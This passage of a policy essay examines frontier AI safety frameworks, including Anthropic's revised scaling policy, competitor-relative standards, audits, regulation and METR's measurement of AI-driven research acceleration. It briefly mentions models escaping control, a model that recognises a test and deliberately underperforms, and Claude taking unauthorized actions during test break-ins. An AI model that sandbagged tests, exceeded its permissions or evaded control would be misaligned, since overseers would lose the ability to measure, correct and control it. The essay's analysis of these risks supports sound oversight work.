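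| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its recommended security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | The clause sets none |
| Meta, February 2025 | It counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model | The definition sets none |

OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards are the most demanding. But the requirement to stay ahead of the worst competitor still lets a company lower its safeguards as that competitor lowers its own. If that competitor went from blocking 95% of dangerous requests to blocking 50%, OpenAI could meet this requirement by blocking 51%, and only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent it from going that low.

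Meta's definition looks the weakest. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could say that the catastrophe might happen without its own model, so on a literal reading neither model would be critical. GovAI could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Google DeepMind instead argues that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. The argument is fairly convincing for safeguards against the theft of model weights, because a thief who fails at one company can try another with an equally good model. It is much less convincing for safeguards that protect a company's own users.

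### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

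Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risk acceptable. It also made protection against state hackers (roughly SL4 on RAND's scale) a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, the policy now has a different starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, but now it begins with weaker requirements for future models. It strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and a public list of non-binding safety goals.

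An appendix in version 3.4 sets out when competitors' conduct would require Anthropic to do more. Its two strongest promises concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research.

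If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead, which a long delay would use up. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying if it has to. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

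Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It made explicit in April 2026 that it may still hold back in such a race, but it has not promised to. Its main duties in that case are to report honestly and get approval. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others have already created.

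### The argument over the change

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, argues that strict promises are only as good as the foresight of the people who make them. A company that guesses wrong may spend its effort on the wrong safeguard, follow the letter of a rule that its staff think is silly, or provoke a backlash against safety work in general. He therefore doesn't present the rewrite as a sad necessity. He wants the most risk reduction for a given commercial burden.

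Karnofsky's main evidence comes from biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time unable to show either. He thinks a company that paused alone at that stage would probably look alarmist, and that some competitors not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity. He also says that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw.

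He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, perhaps for years. That gave people a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Without that penalty, he expects the company to describe the danger more honestly. In his experience, goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons got many departments to cooperate, while the distant goal of stopping the best state hackers led mostly to vague plans and projects that were unlikely to succeed. He does not rule out a pause by Anthropic alone, but thinks nobody can yet specify the right conditions for one.

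The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not pause merely because an old document says so, and he credits it for admitting the change in advance. But he complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that other people had relied on. He quotes a public comment in which Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. When a critic called the conditions for a pause unclear, an Anthropic researcher had accused him of not reading the policy. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

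Mowshowitz argues that breaking a promise does harm even when it is the right decision. Outsiders used to be able to say what would make Anthropic stop, and now they have to trust its leaders' judgement. The old exception applied when another company had crossed a threshold, or was about to, with weaker safeguards. He reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to cross one first. He expects competitors' carelessness to become an excuse for almost any release, and thinks that a company which treats the race as inevitable makes cooperation harder for everyone. He adds that if competition really left Anthropic no choice, its leaders should have been saying so loudly for years and demanding rules for the whole industry.

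Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if all competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that "reality does not grade on a curve". His objection applies to any relative standard for catastrophic risk, because a model that escapes control does the same damage however careful its developer was compared with the rest of the industry.

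Karnofsky is probably right that a promise nobody will keep is worse than none. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a similar view, though they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Compliance with the old policy would also have given an assessor some evidence that Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Under the new policy, the company could comply fully while reporting that the risk is high and going ahead anyway.

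Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a serious cost. Anthropic has moved somewhat in that direction. In September 2026, after the test break-ins, it paused some training, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also covered a delay in training.

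Amodei describes the company's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral, which counts against the most cynical reading of the new policy. But the pause is only days old, and Mowshowitz had a long one in mind.

### Pausing only if everyone else does

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI down. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral* reports that the company said a pause would give governments and researchers time to prepare, and that one company could not manage the problem alone. Anthropic would pause only if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic made this argument three days after filing to go public. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a joint letter that used the milder word "pacing" instead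 of "pausing".

A pledge to stop training if competitors do requires little of a developer until all of them have joined. If six developers each had an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance of getting all six would be 53% (0.9^6), and a single refusal would release the other five. Someone also has to check that training has stopped, and rivals can't easily check one another. The pledge is still useful to a government, because a company that has made it has given up its main objection to a law that would stop every developer.

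Amodei was less enthusiastic in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but argued for a slower pace. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the condition in the June pledge, this one doesn't depend on what competitors do.

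### What a company would have to prove

Suppose a developer wants to relax a safeguard because a competitor has a similar model with weaker protection. GovAI's analysis sets out what the developer would have to establish:

1. The competitor's model really has the dangerous ability.
2. The competitor really lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk from everyone's models.

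Companies struggle to measure dangerous abilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. To judge a competitor's model, it would have to rely largely on the competitor's publications, which may exaggerate what the model can do.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A competitor may keep some of them secret, and others may not show in the model's behaviour. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Missing a safeguard, or failing to recognise an equivalent one, makes the competitor look less careful than it is, and a developer under commercial pressure has a motive not to check carefully. If a developer had an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the three points, it would be right on all of them only 51% of the time.

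Proving that total risk would stay the same is harder still, and the difficulty depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, GovAI lists three conditions: bad actors must already know about the competitor's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. It considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

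It matters how many people know what a competitor's model will do. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and 30 of them know that an obscure model will provide it. If the company behind the best-known chatbot then drops its safeguards because such help is already available, the other 70 can get it too. The company has added no new capability, but it has more than tripled the number of people who can use it.

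The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or encourages delusions, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that relaxes its safeguards puts its own users at risk, even if the first company is already careless.

The problem is even worse for loss of control, because each additional model raises the total risk. Suppose each inadequately controlled model has an independent 1% chance of escaping control. With two such models, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99^2, or about 2%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The company that releases the tenth model raises the total by only about 0.9 percentage points, so it can truthfully call its contribution small, as could the companies that released the other nine. Real models might also exchange code or strategies after escaping, which would push the risk above these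 figures.

Small increases can also compound. If ten companies each accept 10% more risk than the last, total risk ends up 2.6 times as high (1.1^10), even though no company approved a rise of more than 10%. If they had all applied the same limit to the original level, total risk would have risen by at most 10%. GovAI worries about both this slow drift and a sudden collapse, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the rest quickly follow.

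Courts have dealt with the same reasoning before. GovAI describes a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. If courts accepted this argument from all five, none would be held responsible for the death, so courts in some places hold each mine liable. An AI company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later removed it because of a competitor would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

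### When a peer baseline raises a standard and when it lowers one

European transport engineers use a comparison that works in the opposite direction. Under the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A company building a metro line can't justify its risks by pointing to a worse line elsewhere. Because the standard applies to the system overall, designers can accept a little more risk in one part if they remove at least as much from another.

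The principle would not be enough for AI by itself. It assumes that existing systems have a record long enough to show they are acceptably safe, and no frontier model has one. It also limits the risk of each system but not the number of systems, so ten models, each as safe as the first, could still produce the 9.6% above. But it rightly requires a new product to be at least as safe as good existing ones.

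Suppose three developers with similar models block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests, and a fixed rule requires at least 90%. An assessor who requires the fixed minimum or the best practice that others could copy, whichever is higher, will set the standard at 99%. If the best developer slips to 92%, the standard falls to 95%, unless the assessor keeps it at 99% because a developer has already achieved that. It can't fall below 90%, so comparing developers can only raise the standard above the fixed minimum. Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards at similar cost works in the same direction, as does the peer ceiling, although neither is combined with a fixed minimum for the whole industry.

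Suppose there is no fixed rule, and each developer may match the weakest competitor with a similar model. The standard is 80% at first, but if the weakest competitor drops to 50%, everyone else may follow, so the least careful company sets the standard for the industry. Using the average instead raises the standard when good companies improve, but it also makes a mediocre company look better when others get worse.

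A company should sometimes be able to relax a safeguard because of what others have done. If anyone can download an equally capable model without protections, and everyone who might misuse it knows this, a block that annoys thousands of honest biologists may protect nobody. The company should then measure risk from a fixed date, publish its estimates of the total risk and its own share, and let an outsider check its claims about the competitor. It should also limit the argument to the misuse in question, since a competitor's bad record on accidents or control doesn't justify taking more risk in those areas.

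## How regulators and courts can set fixed requirements

A company can rewrite limits it sets for itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it can't change limits set by regulators or courts. A regulator has to decide what to limit, where to set the limit, and who will check compliance. A bad choice on any of these can produce a rule that looks strict but does little.

### What to fix

Capability is the easiest basis for a fixed requirement because evaluators can test it. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released models with strong hacking skills, and Anterola and colleagues compared how each company's policy applied to them. In one test, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI's policy had a threshold for hacking, so the company added safeguards and set up a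 trusted access programme. Anthropic also limited its model's release, but its policy had no such threshold and did not require it to.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule under which any complete attack triggers stronger safeguards. They would fix the model's budget at 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), because models do up to 59% better with ten times as many tokens. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9^10) and look harmless. With 50 attempts, that happens about 0.5% of the time.

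Vague wording can also make a capability threshold ineffective. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could "significantly help" expert teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it conceded that many models already meet a literal reading of those words. It still concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, because that reading didn't capture the risk it had in mind. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but a threshold can't restrain a company that can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

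Lawmakers often use computing power to decide which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company can estimate that number before training starts, which makes the rule easy to apply. But as training methods improve, companies can build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

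The public ultimately cares about risk, but somebody has to calculate it. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. Starting from about $500 billion of cybercrime a year, they estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, one of the figures California and New York use to define a catastrophe. To get below that figure, a company would have to cut the added harm by about 98.5%. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the state laws count the damage from one incident rather than a year's total.

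Most of the inputs are the researchers' guesses, and the calculation leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. The starting figure could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Even at the low end, public access would add about $14 billion, which gives a regulator some reason to object to public access. But a regulator can't use the calculation to show that releasing the model only to vetted customers would be safe enough, because nobody has measured how well the vetting keeps criminals out. The researchers could not produce a figure for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record to check an estimate against.

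A regulator can also set fixed requirements for competence. Aviation regulators certify the aircraft, the airline and the pilots separately, because a careless airline can crash a sound aircraft. An AI regulator could require a developer to show that it can switch off every copy of a dangerous model within an hour. Doing this took OpenAI nine days in July. Such rules fail when inspectors read the emergency manual but never watch a drill. They also can't yet cover alignment, because there is no exam for it.

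Koessler and colleagues advise settling the acceptable risk first and deriving capability thresholds from it. This may suit a regulator even better than a company, since a regulator has no product to launch. But a regulator also needs rules it can enforce this year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* separates problems on which experts lack a consensus from those where they agree but companies have not acted. A regulator can set requirements now where experts agree. Where they don't, a detailed rule would make a guess binding, and the regulator would do better to require each company to publish and defend its own method.

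### At what level

One way to choose a level is to find one that every company already accepts. Anterola and colleagues do this for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, while Anthropic's is progress at twice the normal pace, which they take to mean over a year. If "several months" means three, the two thresholds represent the same gain. Five times the normal pace for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × 0.25, or one extra year of progress, and twice the pace for a year also adds one. Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's version as the common floor because it takes more extreme progress to trigger.

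The two versions match only over those periods. A company that doubled its pace for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress without ever reaching five times the normal pace. A minimum standard that every company has already accepted will usually be the most permissive one available.

A regulator can instead base its requirements on the harm the public wants to prevent. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while California's law treats an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic. A regulator that adopted Anthropic's threshold would ignore many attacks that California already classifies as catastrophic.

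A precise limit can also lead to disputes over results very close to it. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.5 improved experts' work on a biological task, the model raised their scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning level of 2. The trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A regulator should therefore say in advance what happens when the range of plausible values includes the limit. If a mistake could kill thousands of people, the company should have to show that its model is below the limit.

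### Who checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information to examine whole companies as well as models. The auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An audit report should give a separate result for each of these, because a company can follow a weak policy perfectly.

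The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. The first level is the best that outside assessors do now. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level soon for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. So for now a clean audit means that the auditors found nothing wrong in what they saw. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since an update to a model can make a report misleading within days.

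An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose preventing companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor and creating a body to audit the auditors. Their template is the American board that has inspected accounting firms since the Enron scandal, when a leading firm approved misleading accounts. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested developers test one another's models. Competitors have the skills to do this, but they could gain by failing one another's models or by agreeing to pass them.

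Even good outside testers need someone who can act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is the best test so far of how these choices work together. AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to prepare for every other danger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research.

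Doubling the pace of AI progress squares the yearly gain. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times faster to double overall progress. Faster researchers still need computing power for experiments, and they use up the easy ideas sooner.

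The evidence was disputed from the start. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which put the central estimate just under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

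On the same day, 5 November, METR published its own estimate. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. AP (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which leaves out most of this uncertainty.

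METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times normal. That satisfies Anthropic's second condition, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly and substantially due to AI. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would not apply. The common floor of five times the normal pace would not apply either, whether it counted the whole increase or only AI's share.

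Anthropic decided for itself whether it had met the threshold, and reported its decision in the papers it filed before selling shares. Early in November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Allowing expectations to count is good design, because by the time anyone can measure faster progress, the models responsible are already in use. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a less candid company could have reported lower expectations.

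The threshold is mostly an absolute standard. Crossing it brought into force Anthropic's promises about "highly capable" models, but what those promises require depends mostly on Anthropic's lead and how careful its competitors are. A regulator that copies the threshold should also fix what a company must do after crossing it.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Over 11 weeks it saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, though it didn't try those models itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. This is a sensible reason, since publishing the evidence might have worsened the problem it documents, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026),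 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to demand the full report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A regulator could examine such evidence without publishing it, as drug regulators do with trade secrets, and unlike METR it could insist on seeing whatever it needed.

### What current rules compare a company with

Most current rules hold a company mainly to its own policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The framework must describe how the company takes account of recognised standards and best practice, but the law sets no limit on acceptable risk. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a common minimum standard.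 A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works in much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California normally gives 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was a fixed requirement independent of company policy, but it was dropped when the governor negotiated changes.

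Illinois adds a stronger check with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York and sets no limit on risk, so the audits will probably be most useful for showing whether companies keep their promises.

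Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI voluntarily, to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define levels of risk in terms of what its models can do, explain why it considers a level acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still chooses the criteria, but the EU's AI Office can challenge them, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, a standard that rises as other people's methods improve.

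The Code also lets a company do less, for instance by skipping outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This is much stricter than allowing comparison with a careless competitor, because the reference model generally has to have passed a full assessment itself and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. In practice, the reference model will often be one of the company's own earlier models. However, a mistake in the first assessment can carry over to every model that relies on it.

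The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. But minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, and until then the auditors will have little to audit against except each company's own rules.

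### What the proposals would change

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, an earlier version of which OpenAI supported, sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. How strict the requirement is depends on the regulator's test. If the test is whether a new model is riskier than those on sale, even a licensing system would judge developers against their competitors.

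The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That would turn something like Anthropic's research threshold into law. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. If AI progress stays at twice its earlier pace, AI will advance as much in that time as it used to in three years.

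*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes hazard levels in the style of nuclear regulation. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far serious harm from an accident could reach if the safety systems didn't work: beyond the site, across the site, or only near the accident. Applied to AI, this method would stop a company from escaping strict rules by claiming that its safeguards are excellent. The company would first have to state what the model could do without safeguards, then prove, under the rules for that hazard level, that the safeguards work. The hazard is harder to measure for AI, because engineers can weigh plutonium but evaluators may miss some of a model's abilities.

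In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It has power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and because a government agency approves its rules. Without a general requirement to join and government approval of its rules, an AI body would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years. Even with both, an industry body may take the average company's habits as its standard.

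| Rule or proposal | What it mainly compares a company with | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The company's own framework | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mostly the company's own framework | Independent auditors from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Criteria the company chooses and must justify, plus the state of the art | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for many models |
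| White House accord | The company's own controls, then minimum standards due in January 2027 | Auditors hired by the company |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard, but the regulator could block a dangerous model | Outside evaluators and a federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator's test for approval | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits set by the government, including on speed | Government evaluators inside the company |
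| Hassabis's standards body | Rules the industry helps to write | The body itself |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company's policy, the law and best practice | Accredited auditors, with a body to oversee them |

### The tugs without radios

A court can hold a company to a fixed standard even if no legislature has written one. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radios, and their owner pointed out that coastal tug companies didn't generally supply them.

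Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner in 1932. He accepted that common practice is often reasonable, but wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and could have saved the barges. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, may already carry legal force. A court can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable company would do, even if few companies follow them.

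The test break-ins of 2026 look like a modern version of the case, since none of the four developers had made sure that the supplier's test was offline. Suppose a check costs $5,000, and skipping it creates a 1 in 100 chance of doing $2 million of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $20,000, so a court could well find a developer careless for skipping the check, and it would be a poor defence that its competitors skipped it too.

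The precedent helps less with loss of control. Hand could point to a radio that worked, but there is no known method that reliably aligns an AI more capable than people. A judge could still ask why the company built the system without one, but would then have to weigh a probability of harm that experts disagree about enormously. Courts also mostly act after somebody has been harmed. That was soon enough to change how tug companies behaved, but it would be too late if a catastrophe destroyed the company or the court.

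### Clean air and the best available equipment

American environmental law has long used both kinds of fixed requirement. For common air pollutants such as ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set a limit that protects public health, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when setting it. For factories that discharge waste into rivers, the EPA mostly bases limits on what the best available equipment can achieve at a price the industry can afford.

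A rule based on equipment is easier to write and enforce, because an inspector can see whether a factory has the required filter. But a hundred factories with excellent filters can still poison a small river, much as ten carefully made AI models can together create too much risk. A rule based on health limits pollution to a safe level, but the agency has to know what that level is.

A regulator that doesn't know what level is safe may delay setting limits, as the EPA did with toxic air pollutants such as benzene. In 1970 Congress told the agency to limit these pollutants to a level that left an "ample margin of safety". But scientists could not identify a safe level for many substances that cause cancer, and a limit of zero might have closed whole industries. The EPA regulated only seven of the pollutants in twenty years.

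In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and changed the EPA's procedure so that it first looks at what the best factories achieve. Existing factories must at least match the average of the best 12% in their category, or of the best five if the category has fewer than thirty. Within eight years of setting a standard, the agency reviews the remaining risk and tightens the standard if people still lack an ample margin of safety. It usually treats a lifetime cancer risk above about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as too high. It must also check regularly whether better equipment has appeared.

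A regulator that waits for a defensible limit on AI risk before acting could lose twenty years, as the EPA did. But if it relies only on best practice, it would never find out whether the best companies are safe enough. The 1990 law avoids both mistakes for pollution, although its eight-year wait would be far too long for AI.

### Stale tests, delayed releases and small companies

Fixed requirements go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Leading models score about 93% on one well-known hacking test, so it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. This problem mainly concerns the tests, so lawmakers can put the harm to be prevented in the statute, let a technical body choose the tests, and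 give each test an expiry date. Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring progress with an index that combines many tests and can add new ones as old ones become too easy.

The baseline pace for measuring acceleration, by contrast, should stay fixed. If the regulator kept recalculating it from recent years, steady acceleration would raise the baseline, and a company might never appear to exceed it.

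Companies can also time their releases to stay just under a limit. When Anterola and colleagues tried their rule on Mythos Preview, they found that Anthropic's models had improved at 2.7 times the earlier pace, about 44 points a year on Anthropic's index, up from 16. Suppose a later model gains 30 points in 100 days. That is about 110 points a year, or 6.7 times the earlier pace, which exceeds the limit of five times. If the company delays the release by 40 days, the measured pace falls to 78 points a year, or 4.8 times, and the model passes. The company could use the model internally throughout the delay.

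A regulator can close this gap by counting time limits from the date staff get access to a model. METR relied on such dates at Anthropic, so companies have the information. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does worse is harder to deal with, because it may fool the company as well as the regulator. That is a good reason not to base a whole rule on one test result.

Fixed requirements can also favour large companies. A $5 million audit takes 1% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.01% if it earns $50 billion. California and New York deal with this by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exemption spares small companies paperwork, but a small company can build a dangerous model, and if it publishes the weights, it may do more harm than a large company that keeps control of its weights. A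 safer rule would cover every developer whose models have dangerous abilities, with public money to help small developers pay for audits. A standard based on the industry's best practice doesn't remove the problem either, because smaller companies may not be able to afford what the richest ones do.

### A fixed floor and a rising standard

If AI rules combined requirements the way the pollution law does, a developer would have to meet a fixed minimum whatever others do, and also match the best methods that competitors have shown to be practical. The events of 2026 give some idea of how well this would work.

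In the test break-ins, a fixed minimum that barred companies from running a hacking test without confirming that it was offline would have caught the mistake all four made. Comparing the companies with each other could not reveal that mistake because they shared it.

The rising standard is more useful for the risk that models will help people make biological weapons. Nobody can yet calculate a defensible limit on that risk, but once Anthropic's classifiers had proved affordable, a regulator could have required similar protection from every developer with a comparable model. Some companies might hesitate to try an expensive safeguard if its success would make it compulsory. But the company that developed it would have a lead over competitors who had to copy it, and could sell it to them.

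Neither duty is much help yet with AI that speeds up AI research. No company has shown a safe way to manage it, so there is no best practice to copy, and the companies' own thresholds range from two to five times the normal pace of research. A regulator could still require a developer to report its pace to someone allowed to see the redacted evidence. It could also refuse permission to go faster until the developer shows that it can monitor its models and stop them. Developers would probably object that this amounts to requiring a licence for research, but governments already require one for work with smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world may store.

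## How critics and funders can choose a comparison

A regulator can refuse a developer permission to go ahead, but critics, investors, donors and job applicants can only give or withhold support, such as praise, money or work. The comparison they need depends on whether they have already decided that some developer will get their support.

A hospital that has decided to buy a chatbot for its appointment letters has to pick one, so it needs to compare developers with each other. A donor who could give the same money to a malaria charity doesn't have to pick any developer, so before asking which is the most careful, the donor needs an absolute standard for how much danger a company may create and still deserve support. The donor also needs an estimate of what would happen without the gift.

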